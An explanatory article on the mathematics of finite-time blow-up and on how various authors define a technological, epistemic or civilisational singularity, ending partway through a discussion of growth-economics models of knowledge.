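# Can Knowledge or the Pace of Change Become Infinite in Finite Time? Formal Definitions of the Singularity

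## What does it mean for a quantity to become infinite in finite time?

In mathematics, a quantity diverges in finite time if it passes every finite value before some fixed date. Mathematicians also call this blow-up or a finite-time singularity. Writers on technology use the word "singularity" for a coming break in human affairs, and some of the models behind this usage contain a singularity in the strict sense. In these models, the stock of knowledge, economic output, or the speed of change becomes infinite at a date that one can calculate. Many others use the word much more loosely.

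The models assume that knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, so the larger the stock of knowledge, the faster people add to it. This feedback may only make growth fast, or it may make the quantity infinite by a specific date. A little calculus gives the condition that separates the two cases.

### Level, rate of change and growth rate

Suppose a library holds a million books (its level) and adds 20,000 a year (its rate of change). Its growth rate is the yearly addition as a fraction of the level, here 2% a year. People who talk about "accelerating progress" often switch between these three quantities, even though they can move in opposite directions. If the library keeps adding 20,000 books a year, then after fifty years it will hold two million books and its growth rate will have fallen to 1%.

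To keep growing at 2% a year, the library must add more books each year than the year before. Growth at a constant percentage rate is called exponential. If x is the level, t is the time in years and k is the growth rate, then the rate of change is dx/dt = k·x. The solution is x(t) = x0·e^(kt), where x0 is the starting level. The doubling time is ln 2 / k (ln, or log, is the natural logarithm throughout). At 2% a year, the doubling time is 34.7 years. At 1%, the growth rate of the world's population around 2010, it is 69 years, as Hüsler and Sornette (2011) point out in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*.

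Exponential growth never becomes infinite in finite time. At a continuous growth rate of 2% a year, a level doubles every 34.7 years, however large it already is. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many doublings, and since each takes the same time, they would never finish. A level that starts at 1 reaches about 485 million after a thousand years and a number with 87 digits after ten thousand. Goodman's (2026) *Blow-up*, a set of course notes from New York University, gives the general rule that linear differential equations do not allow blow-up. For a level to become infinite in finite time, its growth rate must rise without limit, because a ceiling on the rate would keep the level at or below an ordinary exponential.

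### The power-law growth equation

The usual way to let the growth rate depend on the level is to raise the level to a power:

dx/dt = k·x^φ

φ is the returns exponent. When the level doubles, the rate of change is multiplied by 2^φ, so it doubles if φ = 1, quadruples if φ = 2, and rises by 41% if φ = 1/2. The growth rate is k·x^(φ−1), so as the level rises, the growth rate rises if φ is above 1 and falls if φ is below 1.

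To solve the equation, divide both sides by x^φ and integrate from the start. For any φ other than 1 this gives

x(t) = [x0^(1−φ) + (1−φ)·k·t]^(1/(1−φ))

and everything turns on the sign of 1−φ.

When φ is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and the level grows as a power of time. For φ = 1/2, x0 = 1 and k = 0.02, the solution is x = (1 + 0.01·t)². The level reaches 4 in year 100 and 9 in year 200, while the doublings lengthen from 41 years to 59 and then 83. Growth never stops, although the growth rate keeps falling. Groth, Koch and Steger (2024) complain in *When economic growth is less than exponential* that growth theory usually offers only exponential growth or stagnation, when a continuum of paths lies between them. On those paths, the growth rate's percentage rate of decline is proportional to the growth rate itself, as in this equation for φ below 1.

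With φ equal to 1 the equation is the exponential one again.

With φ above 1 the exponent outside the bracket is negative, so the bracket belongs in a denominator, and it shrinks at a constant pace:

x(t) = 1 / [x0^(1−φ) − (φ−1)·k·t]^(1/(φ−1))

The denominator reaches zero, and the level passes every finite value, at the divergence date

t* = x0^(1−φ) / (k·(φ−1))

This is called hyperbolic growth because the curve is a hyperbola when φ = 2. *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa, 2010) gives the same date and applies the equation to cracks, for instance in an aircraft wing, which lengthen faster the longer they are.

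Sandberg reports in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that, for φ below 1, running the equation backwards gives a level of zero at a finite date in the past. In the example with φ = 1/2, that date is year −100. Only exponential growth, where φ = 1, neither starts from zero at a finite date nor becomes infinite at one.

### A worked example

Let x0 = 1 and k = 0.02 a year, so that growth starts at 2% a year whatever φ is. With φ = 1, the quantity doubles every 34.7 years. With φ = 2, the solution is x = 50/(50 − t). The first doubling takes 25 years, the second takes 12.5, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years because the doubling times add up to exactly 50 years, so t* is year 50. Most of the growth comes at the very end. The quantity is only 50 at year 49, but it reaches about 18,000 a day before t* and about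 1.6 billion one second before.

With φ = 1.1, growth looks almost exponential at first. The first doubling takes 33.5 years, and each later one is about 7% shorter than the last. These doubling times also have a finite sum, which puts t* at year 500. Johansen and Sornette (2001) state in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that any positive power of the level in the growth rate, however small, is enough for a singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same by experimenting with a computer algebra program. In his *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the exponent is (n+1)/n, the starting level and k are both 1, and the level diverges at time n. A larger n brings the exponent closer to 1 and delays the divergence, but the divergence still occurs for any finite n.

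If g0 is the initial growth rate, k·x0^(φ−1), then t* = 1 / ((φ−1)·g0). If the power law holds, today's growth rate and φ are enough to calculate the date of divergence. When φ is near 1, a small error in φ changes that date greatly. At 2% growth, the divergence is 1,000 years away if φ is 1.05 and 250 years away if φ is 1.2. The date depends on the starting level as well as the equation, which is why Johansen and Sornette call the singularity "movable".

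The solution does not exist past the divergence date. The formula 50/(50 − t) still gives −5 for year 60, but a quantity that only increases cannot get from 1 to −5. Goodman concludes that the equation must stop being an accurate model some time before t*, because the physical quantity it describes cannot become infinite. A crack in a wing, for example, reaches the edge of the wing before its length can become infinite. Cook (2024), in *Blow up in finite time*, notes that a numerical solver run past the blow-up will return a finite but meaningless value without warning.

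If a level becomes infinite in finite time, its rate of change and growth rate do too, but its rate of change can also become infinite while the level stays finite. For example, if x = 10 − √(25 − t), the level rises from 5 to 10 by year 25, while its rate of change, 1/(2·√(25 − t)), grows without limit as that year approaches. Johansen and Sornette give a similar example, in which a population stays finite at the critical date and only its growth rate diverges. A model can therefore include an infinite pace of change without an infinite amount of knowledge.

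### The blow-up condition

The power law is only one way in which growth might depend on the level. For the general equation dx/dt = f(x), with f positive, there is a test that does not require a solution. At level x the quantity moves at speed f(x), so a small gain dx takes a time of dx/f(x). In the example with φ = 2, a gain of 0.01 takes half a year at the start, when the speed is 0.02 a year. At level 10 the speed is 2 a year and the same gain takes less than two days. The date at which the level becomes infinite is the sum of the times for all the small gains from x0 upwards:

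t* = ∫ dx / f(x), taken from x0 to infinity

If the sum is finite, the level diverges on that date. If it is infinite, the level never diverges. This is Osgood's criterion, after the mathematician W. F. Osgood, who published the work behind it in 1898. (The name is ambiguous. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Osgood criterion* is a condition for an equation to have only one solution, and it uses a similar integral taken near zero.)

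A rough estimate of the integral is often good enough because, as Cook observes, a bound on the integral is also a bound on the date. Suppose f(x) = 0.02·(x² + x), starting at x = 1. This speed is greater than 0.02·x² but at most twice as great, so x must become infinite between year 25 and year 50. Solving the integral exactly gives a date of about year 34.7.

The requirement that f be positive also matters. The function f(x) = 0.02·(x² − x), for example, is negative between 0 and 1. It could describe a stock of knowledge that grows at a rate proportional to its square and loses 2% a year to forgetting. A stock that starts above 1 diverges, while one that starts below 1 shrinks towards zero.

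Osgood's criterion in this form covers only equations where the growth rate depends on x alone. Ceballos-Lira and colleagues extend it to dx/dt = a(t)·f(x), where a(t) might stand for outside effort that varies from year to year. For x to diverge, the effort summed over all time must exceed a fixed total. If f(x) = x² and x starts at 1, that total is 1. With a constant effort of 0.02 a year, x diverges in year 50. If the effort starts at 0.02 but fades by 1% a year, it sums to 2, and x still diverges, but in year 69. If it fades by 3% a year, it sums to only two thirds, and x levels off at 3 even though the feedback is just as strong.

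Quantities can also diverge without strong feedback in any single variable. Suppose x and y each grow at a rate of 0.02·x·y. If either is held constant, the other grows exponentially. But if both vary and start at 1, they stay equal, so each follows dx/dt = 0.02·x² and diverges in year 50. Hüsler and Sornette prove a more general version for population and technology, and warn that analyzing one variable at a time would miss the effect.

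### Faster than exponential, and still finite

Super-exponential growth is growth that eventually overtakes every exponential. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study of AI systems that help to build their successors, expresses this as the condition that the growth rate f(x)/x rises past every constant as x increases. When f is a power of x, every exponent above 1 gives both super-exponential growth and divergence in finite time. For some other forms of f, growth is super-exponential but x stays finite at every finite time.

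The standard example is f(x) = x·log x. The proportional growth rate of x is the rate of change of log x, so in this case log x grows in proportion to itself. The logarithm therefore grows exponentially, and x grows as the exponential of an exponential, which is extremely fast but finite at every date. With f(x) = x·(log x)², log x follows the power law with φ = 2, so both log x and x become infinite in finite time. The times needed to multiply x repeatedly by a fixed factor shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 in the first case, a series with an infinite sum, and like 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 in the second, a series with a finite sum.

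The table compares six equations, each starting at a level of 1 and a growth rate of 2% a year. Following Moravec, it replaces log x with 1 + log x, because log 1 is zero and growth would otherwise never begin.

| dx/dt | First four doublings (years) | Level in year 40 | Divergence date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02·√x | 41.4, 58.6, 82.8, 117.2 | 1.96 | never |
| 0.02·x | 34.7, 34.7, 34.7, 34.7 | 2.23 | never |
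| 0.02·x^1.1 | 33.5, 31.2, 29.2, 27.2 | 2.30 | year 500 |
| 0.02·x·(1 + log x) | 26.3, 17.2, 12.7, 10.2 | 3.41 | never |
| 0.02·x·(1 + log x)² | 20.5, 8.6, 4.7, 3.0 | 54.6 | year 50 |
| 0.02·x² | 25, 12.5, 6.3, 3.1 | 5 | year 50 |

In the third and fourth rows, the double exponential never diverges and the curve with φ = 1.1 does, yet the double exponential is larger for practically the whole five hundred years. In year 499, just before the φ = 1.1 curve diverges, its value has 27 digits, while the double exponential's has more than nine thousand. Divergence describes where a curve ends up, and it is a poor guide to how fast the curve grows at any level that anyone could care about.

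Shrinking doubling times don't prove divergence either, since they also shrink towards zero in the fourth row. In a simpler example from Forethought, a measure grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on. Its growth is super-exponential, but it remains finite at all times.

The gap between exponential and divergent growth is narrow, and it is less clear how seriously to take it. Moravec found that multiplying the growth rate by further factors, a logarithm of the logarithm and so on, gives still faster growth without divergence, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 brings the singularity back. Forethought suggests that x·log x could arise in practice if x is the number of researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, but concedes that a small extra drag would upset this balance. The gap is perhaps a curiosity for smooth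 growth, but it is much wider for processes that advance in separate steps.

### Why data alone cannot establish divergence

The integral in the blow-up condition has an upper limit of infinity, but records cover only the levels reached so far. Whether the quantity becomes infinite in finite time depends on how f behaves above the highest of those levels.

Suppose a quantity follows dx/dt = 0.02·x² exactly until it reaches 1,000, late in year 49, after which its growth rate stays constant. It then doubles every 13 days and never diverges. Up to that point, even with perfect measurements, no one could distinguish it from a quantity that becomes infinite within three weeks. Conversely, suppose a quantity grows at a steady 2% a year for 345 years, until it too reaches 1,000, and its growth rate then rises in proportion to its level. It diverges fifty years later, even though the data for the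 first 345 years were perfectly exponential.

These examples are contrived, but real records raise the same difficulty. Hüsler and Sornette fitted an exponential and a divergent power law to the carbon dioxide content of the atmosphere. For 1959 to 2009 the two curves are almost indistinguishable and fit about equally well, although only the power law becomes infinite at a finite date, 2132. For 1850 to 1954 the fits are again equally good, and the power law diverges in 2304. Over the whole span from 1850 to 2009 the power law fits better and diverges in 2129, but this fit joins ice-core data to measurements of air, which Hüsler and Sornette admit is not fully warranted. They also compared the power law only with an exponential, and a double exponential would also have curved upwards without diverging in finite time.

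If the rate of change more than doubles each time the level doubles, that favours divergence, and Forethought accepts it as limited evidence. But calculating a divergence date always requires assuming a form for f at levels nobody has observed. For the power law, the assumption is that the exponent stays the same at all higher levels.

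## What do different authors mean by a singularity?

Most people who have written about a coming singularity gave no equation for growth, so there is no f(x) to test against the blow-up condition. They did name something that changes, such as the pace of technology, the intelligence of machines or people's ability to see ahead, but almost all of them could be right even if it never became infinite.

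### Verbal definitions, from von Neumann to Kurzweil

Discussions of the singularity usually start with a conversation in the 1950s between the mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. In a 1958 tribute that Sandberg quotes, Ulam recalled discussing how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster, as if approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The remark doesn't require anything to become infinite. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function has no limit, finite or infinite (for example z = 0 for e^(1/z), where z is a complex number). Ulam only paraphrased the conversation, so it is hard to know whether von Neumann had the technical sense in mind.

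The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion". He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers examined this argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) and called the intelligence explosion the singularity.

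Good's quantity is intelligence, and he gives a reason to expect it to rise from one machine to the next. But a sequence can rise forever and stay below a ceiling, as 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on stays below 2. Good's famous passage doesn't include the assumption needed for an explosion, that the gains do not shrink too quickly, or the additional assumption about generation times needed for intelligence to become infinite by a fixed date.

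Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". In a 1983 magazine article, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he compared the creation of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole, because nobody could see past it. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) names four routes to such intelligence: computers, computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and thought von Neumann had meant only ordinary progress.

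Vinge comes close to describing a divergence when he expects each new intelligence to create a still greater one in a still shorter time. But he does not say how fast these intervals shrink, and shrinking intervals can still add up to an infinite time. He calls the process "an exponential runaway", which, taken literally, would not reach infinity in finite time.

In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He writes that growth will look vertical to people who have not enhanced their brains, but that the growth rates "will still be finite". If the rate of progress doubles every decade, as he believes, the twenty-first century will contain about 14,800 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.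 Kurzweil's own estimate is on the order of 20,000. Either total is finite, and so is the total for any later century.

An exponential curve also has no special date, unlike a hyperbolic curve, which singles out t*. Moving ten years along an exponential multiplies every value by the same constant, so the curve has the same shape everywhere. Kurzweil writes of a "knee of the curve", the stage at which exponential growth becomes noticeable, but its position depends on the scale of the graph. He therefore needs another way to date his Singularity, and several of the milestones in his chapter come from comparing machines with human brains. He also describes growth rates that grow exponentially, but this double exponential is finite at every date too.

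### Sandberg's nine meanings

Sandberg collected nine meanings of "technological singularity" from the literature. He complains that the word has led people to assume that every such claim involves a mathematical singularity, and so to dismiss them all as unphysical. The table lists the nine meanings and shows whether each requires anything to diverge.

| Sandberg's meaning | What changes | Must anything become infinite? |
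|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology, which grows exponentially or faster | No |
| B. Self-improving technology | The speed of development, as better tools help to build better tools | Only if the feedback is strong enough |
| C. Intelligence explosion | The intelligence of systems that improve themselves | Only if the feedback is strong enough |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Machine intelligence, which passes the human level | No |
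| E. Prediction horizon | How far ahead people can see | No |
| F. Phase transition | The way life or society is organised | No |
| G. Complexity disaster | Payoffs and instability, which rise together until a crisis | No, the crisis changes the dynamics first |
| H. Inflexion point | Growth, which stops speeding up and starts to slow | No, the level has a ceiling |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field | Yes |

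Only "infinite progress" is divergence by definition, and Sandberg says that few people, if any, find it plausible. He names the physicist Frank Tipler as a possible exception. In Tipler's Omega Point theory, the universe collapses and the information in it becomes infinite at the final moment. The collapse takes a finite time by a physical clock, but the beings inside would experience an infinite time before the final moment and nothing after it.

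Sandberg defines infinite progress by the rate of progress, so a model would also qualify if its pace of change became infinite while its stock of knowledge stayed finite.

His remark is about what people believe, not how common divergent models are. He puts a family of economic growth models under infinite progress, as well as under accelerating change and self-improving technology. A researcher can use such models without expecting anything to become infinite. Johansen and Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, call singularities idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". On this reading, the divergence date marks roughly when the model stops working and another pattern of growth begins.

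The "inflexion point" is the furthest from divergence. It belongs to logistic growth, the S-shaped curve, for which Sandberg gives the equation

dx/dt = r·(K − x)·x

where K is the most that anyone can ever know. Suppose that K is 100 and that knowledge starts at 1 and grows at just under 2% a year. It reaches 50 in about year 230 and is then gaining 0.5 a year, more than at any other time. That is the date of the "singularity". Afterwards the gains shrink, and knowledge creeps up towards 100.

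Sandberg credits this meaning partly to the forecaster Theodore Modis, who still defends the S-curve. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) defines complexity as the rate at which entropy increases. If entropy follows an S-curve, complexity rises to a peak and then falls, and Modis thinks it is at its peak now. He uses this to argue against the singularity hypothesis, so Sandberg's list includes a meaning from someone who expects a slowdown rather than runaway growth.

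### What the definitions have in common

Three groups stand out in Sandberg's list: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He credits the grouping to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998 and to a 2007 discussion by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. People often call the groups Yudkowsky's three schools.

The schools share a name, but their assumptions can conflict. Extending a curve to date the Singularity means assuming that the trend will hold until then, whereas a prediction horizon is a point where trends are no longer a guide. Vinge relied on both ideas. He based his thirty-year forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he also thought that people would have to discard their old models when the Singularity came. These views are consistent only if the curve is used to predict when superhuman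 intelligence will arrive and not what will follow.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argues that every careful account of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century has three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He had earlier edited a volume whose definition left out superintelligence because he took it as implied. Acceleration, in his account, can apply to almost any quantity, including computations per dollar, economic output and the spacing of milestones in evolution. He uses "discontinuity" to mean a turning point in history, and traces the metaphor to black holes rather than to mathematics. The quantities physicists use become "infinite, or rather meaningless" at the centre of a black hole. Eden suggests that an IQ score would likewise be meaningless for a mind vastly more intelligent than ours.

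So Eden's discontinuity is a failure of measurement, and the level of intelligence could still be finite. Similarly, a thermometer that stops at 50 degrees can't measure the temperature of a furnace, even though that temperature is finite.

Some accounts of the singularity don't fit Eden's formula. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year while human intelligence stays constant. If people are at 100 and machines start at 10 and gain 2 a year, the machines catch up after 45 years and then pass them, without any acceleration. The population models behind the "complexity disaster" accelerate all the way to a divergence date but contain no superintelligence. Eden also cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies that the next step would be any more of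 a break than earlier ones in cosmic history.

### Kendiukhov's weak and strong singularity

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. He prefers the strong definition because people disagree about how to measure intelligence and how much of it would count as a singularity, whereas intelligence that approaches infinity would pass any threshold they proposed. This argument does not obviously extend to definitions based on a prediction horizon or a new form of society, which are not levels of machine intelligence.

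His model has two stages. At first, human engineers improve AI, whose level is A. Human intelligence is a constant, I, and A grows at a rate proportional to it:

dA/dt = k·I·A

This is ordinary exponential growth. When A reaches I, it makes sense to let AI do the engineering, so A takes the place of I:

dA/dt = k·A²

This is the power law with φ = 2, and it diverges.

As an example, Kendiukhov measures AI by processor performance, which he assumes doubles every 18 months, a continuous growth rate of about 46% a year. He sets A at 1 and I at 100, because the Summit supercomputer could do about 10^17 operations a second and a median estimate for the brain is 10^19. AI would then reach the human level in about 10 years and become infinite 2.2 years later. With 2019 as the starting year, the singularity falls at around 2030. Kendiukhov calls the calculation an illustration and thinks the date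 is probably too early.

Kendiukhov also says the date depends little on I, because each tenfold error in I moves the date by less than five years. But the estimates of brain performance he cites range from 3×10^13 to 10^25. The highest puts the divergence in about 2061. Under the lowest, Summit was already more than 3,000 times as powerful as a brain, and running the model backwards puts the divergence in about 2004. No divergence happened then, so either that estimate is too low or computers do not start to engineer themselves when their raw speed matches a brain's. He accepts that a computer as powerful as the brain would not automatically be as intelligent as a human.

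As with any power law, the date also depends heavily on the exponent. If growth is still 46% a year when AI reaches the human level, an exponent of 1.1 instead of 2 stretches the second stage from 2.2 years to about 22. We cannot estimate the exponent from first-stage data, because A does not yet affect its own growth as it later will. Kendiukhov points out that any form of the second stage can be made to fit today's growth by choosing k. He hopes that the change will be gradual, so that growth starts to rise above the exponential trend before AI reaches the human level, which would give some warning.

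Kendiukhov attributes all of the growth in the first stage to engineers of constant intelligence working with existing technology. But Kurzweil observes that the computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue. If some of the first-stage growth came from this extra money and labour, then Kendiukhov's k is too high, and AI engineers with a fixed budget would improve themselves more slowly than he calculates.

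If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A, the second stage is a double exponential and there is no strong singularity. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones call growth a "type I" explosion if growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every date, and a "type II" explosion if output becomes infinite in finite time. Kurzweil's double exponential is a type I explosion, and Kendiukhov's strong singularity is the counterpart of type II for machine intelligence.

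Kendiukhov then adds random shocks, which get larger as A grows:

dA = k·A²·dt + σ·A²·dW

Here dW is a small random change and σ sets its size. He simulated the equation with k and σ both set to 0.05. Without shocks, his model exploded after 25 periods. With shocks, some runs exploded at around period 26, others at 85 or 180, and some did not explode within the 200 periods he simulated. He concludes that large enough shocks can postpone the singularity beyond any reasonable time. They can also make hyperbolic growth look exponential.

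The mathematics supports a stronger conclusion than Kendiukhov's, namely that A never becomes infinite if σ is above zero, however small σ is. For A to become infinite, 1/A has to reach zero. Under Itô's rules, the calculus for random processes that Kendiukhov uses, the average change in 1/A per unit of time is −k + σ²·A. Once A is greater than k/σ², which is 20 in his example, this change is positive and pushes 1/A away from zero. Close to zero, 1/A behaves like the distance between a fixed point and a particle moving randomly in three dimensions, which never hits the point exactly. The explosions in the simulation must therefore be either very high but finite peaks or errors from advancing time in steps. This result depends on the particular form of the shocks, and shocks that grew more slowly with A need not have the same effect. But it shows that a definition that requires true infinity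 can fail because of a disturbance that would hardly matter in practice.

A formal definition of the singularity need not involve divergence. In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) offer what they call a formal metric of a singularity, by which they mean artificial general intelligence that surpasses human intelligence. They list nine abilities, such as learning and creativity, and seven achievements of AI, such as Deep Blue's chess victory over Kasparov. They then use Bayes' theorem to update a probability for each ability, and average the results to get 83%. They chose the input probabilities themselves, and two of the nine abilities remain at their starting value of 50% for lack of evidence. The 83% summarizes their opinions about whether an event will happen and does not involve a growing quantity.

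### Three ideas of an epistemic singularity

"Epistemic singularity" has no settled definition. Writers use it and similar phrases, such as "cognitive singularity", for three quite different ideas. In each, human knowledge breaks down or grows uncontrollably in some sense.

For Vinge, a singularity is a point beyond which prediction fails. He reports that science fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations led to things they could not imagine. Kurzweil thinks that the singularity will seem like an abrupt break only from our currently limited point of view, and that people who merge with their technology will understand more.

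Prediction can fail without superhuman minds or unusual growth. In 1873, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote about "singular points", where an influence too small to notice decides a large outcome. He thought prediction becomes impossible at such points. One of his examples, which Transpolitica quotes, is a rock loosened by frost and balanced on a mountainside.

The modern version of this idea is chaos. In the logistic map, a simple model of a population with limited resources, next year's level is r·x·(1 − x), where x is this year's level as a fraction of the maximum and r sets the strength of growth. *Visual Analysis of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2016) compares r = 2.7 with r = 3.9. At 2.7, two populations that start at slightly different levels move closer together, while at 3.9 they move apart exponentially until their levels are unrelated. Even at 3.9, neither population exceeds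 0.975 of the maximum after the first year, so neither grows toward infinity.

How far ahead can anyone see in such a system? If a small error δ grows like δ·e^(λt), it reaches a size Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, after

T = ln(Δ/δ) / λ

The rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. Suppose λ is 0.5 a year, and people can measure the present level to within a millionth and tolerate an error of a tenth. Their forecasts will stay within that limit for 23 years. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only 14 years. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (2025) points out that cyclical as well as chaotic systems are practically impossible to forecast very far ahead, because no model matches reality exactly. For example, a forecaster who gets the length of a cycle wrong by 1% will predict a trough instead of a peak after fifty cycles.

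Chaos limits how far ahead people can forecast, but that limit moves forward with time. If forecasts are good for 23 years today, they will also be good for 23 years a decade from now, so the horizon will be ten years later. Vinge's wall is fixed at the arrival of superhuman intelligence, so people get closer to it every year.

Anyone who knows the equation exactly can predict the curve 50/(50 − t) up to year 50. But if the true value of k is 1% higher than a forecaster believes, the level in year 49 will be about 98 instead of the predicted 50. Forecasts get worse near t* because small errors in the estimated date of the divergence turn into large errors in the level. A divergence can therefore be foreseeable in principle, and a model can also have a prediction horizon without a divergence.

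The term can also mean that people produce knowledge faster than they can absorb or check it. Anthony Judge's draft essay *Emerging Memetic Singularity in the Global Knowledge Society* (2009), from his website Laetus in Praesens, describes a "knowledge-information singularity", which occurs when the amount of new knowledge that matters for survival exceeds what people can process, even collectively. Judge thinks this may well happen before a technological singularity.

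Singh (2025), in *Epistemic Destabilization*, gives a similar idea some notation, although he does not call it a singularity. V is the output of claims, such as papers, legal briefs and summaries, and C is the capacity of reviewers, editors and courts to check them. Singh argues that generative AI raises V much faster than C, and that tired reviewers then start to judge by fluency and format instead of tracing claims to evidence. He also expects AI systems to learn from one another's output, which would make errors more uniform and harder to notice. His measure of resilience is

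R = dC/dt − dV/dt

and he treats a long period of negative R as a sign of approaching collapse. He analyses no data and offers the scheme for others to test.

The measure has a flaw because it compares changes in capacity and output but ignores their levels. Suppose that reviewers can check 1,000 claims a year and add capacity for 10 more each year, while authors produce 100 claims a year and add 20 each year. R is negative from the start, but the reviewers can check every claim for the next 90 years. The event that Judge describes happens when output overtakes capacity. This can happen when both grow at constant rates, so neither has to accelerate or become infinite.

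Finally, the term can mean that some measure of what people or machines know diverges in finite time. This is the knowledge singularity, and it is the only one of the three ideas to which the blow-up condition applies. It does not necessarily imply the other two. A model in which knowledge diverges may not represent whether anyone has checked that knowledge, and the errors that limit forecasts of a chaotic system would exist even if the stock of knowledge stayed constant.

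### Civilisational singularity

The term "civilisational singularity" is no better defined. The idea goes back to von Neumann, who spoke of a singularity in the history of the human race. Authors have since used similar language for collapse, for the merger of societies, and for major transitions in general. Judge mentions a "technological singularity of civilization" and suspects it has more to do with societal collapse than with superintelligence.

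Much of this language comes from Big History, a field that studies the history of the universe, life and humanity as a single process. Some of its authors list major turning points, from the origin of life to the digital revolution, and find that the gaps between them shrink towards zero at a calculable date. In these models, the frequency of turning points diverges, but there is no measure of civilisation's level that could become infinite.

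*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) surveys several interpretations of the singularity date. Some researchers take it as a sign that growth is unsustainable and must soon slow down, or that a change of regime is coming. Others, particularly in Big History, expect a technological shift, and a few speculate about the civilisations that might follow it. The Russian scientist Andrey Korotayev argues that no real process reaches a singularity, because growth tends to follow an S-curve. He prefers the term "singularity zone", as a metaphor for the passage from one state to another.

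*Global Society as Singularity and Point of Transition to the New Phase* (Dobrolyubov, 2019) defines a singularity as the appearance of a new kind of process or the passage from one process to another, not in the mathematical sense. Dobrolyubov finds two such transitions between the phases of social evolution. The first was the Neolithic transition, around 10,000 BC, when hunter-gatherer bands became settled communities. He argues that competition has since driven societies to grow larger and more complex, and that the next transition will come when a single society includes all of humanity, after which only knowledge and technology will continue to evolve. In this account, the growing quantity is the size of societies, which cannot exceed the number of people alive.

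Dobrolyubov does have an equation. He dates the nth major transformation of society to the year

T(n) = −11214 + 1893·n

where negative years are BC. The transformations are evenly spaced, 1,893 years apart, so social change does not even accelerate, and the global singularity is simply number eight in the series. It falls in AD 3930. Most of the forecasts he cites, which extrapolate accelerating trends, put their singularities in the first half or the middle of the twenty-first century.

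## Can knowledge become infinite in an economic growth model?

Growth economists treat knowledge as a quantity, A, that raises what people can produce, and they give it an equation of its own:

dA/dt = g·A^φ

This is the power law with A as the level, so knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date if g stays constant and φ is above 1. Economists have argued about φ since around 1990, mostly in trying to explain why rich countries grow so steadily. They usually took infinite knowledge in a model as a sign that the model was flawed.

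### How existing ideas affect research

The constant g combines the number of researchers with their productivity. The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If A doubles and the researchers stay the same, they produce 2^φ times as many new ideas a year. Earlier ideas help when φ is positive, as calculus helps a physicist, and make new ones harder to find when φ is negative, usually because people found the easy ones first. Economists call this second effect "fishing out".

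Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, describes the choice in terms of single innovations. Suppose A is 100 and researchers make ten innovations a year. If each innovation raises A by 0.2%, knowledge grows by about 2% a year forever, and φ is 1. If each adds a fixed 0.2 units, the growth rate falls to 1% after fifty years, and φ is 0. Solow did not know which assumption was better, and complained that theorists who pick the stronger one are assuming their conclusion. For φ to be above 1, each innovation would have to raise knowledge by a larger percentage than the last.

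Existing ideas can therefore help researchers a great deal even if φ is well below 1. At φ = 1/2, quadrupling the stock of knowledge doubles the number of new ideas per year but halves the growth rate of knowledge.

### Romer's and Jones's equations

In Paul Romer's model of 1990, A is a count of designs for new goods, and

dA/dt = δ·H·A

where H is the amount of skilled labour in research and δ is its productivity. Here φ is exactly 1, so a fixed research staff keeps knowledge growing exponentially forever. But the growth rate is δ·H, so doubling the research staff also doubles the growth rate. Jones (1995) argued that this "scale effect" conflicts with the record of the industrialised economies. The number of scientists had risen rapidly, while income per person went on growing at a remarkably stable rate, as Dalgaard and Kreiner recount in *Endogenous Growth* (2003).

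Jones changed the equation to

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ, with φ below 1

where L is the number of researchers and λ allows for duplicated work. (If λ is 1/2, four times as many researchers produce only twice as many ideas.) The growth rate of knowledge is now δ·L^λ / A^(1−φ). It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow at the same pace. If L grows at a rate n, that happens when knowledge grows at

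λ·n / (1−φ)

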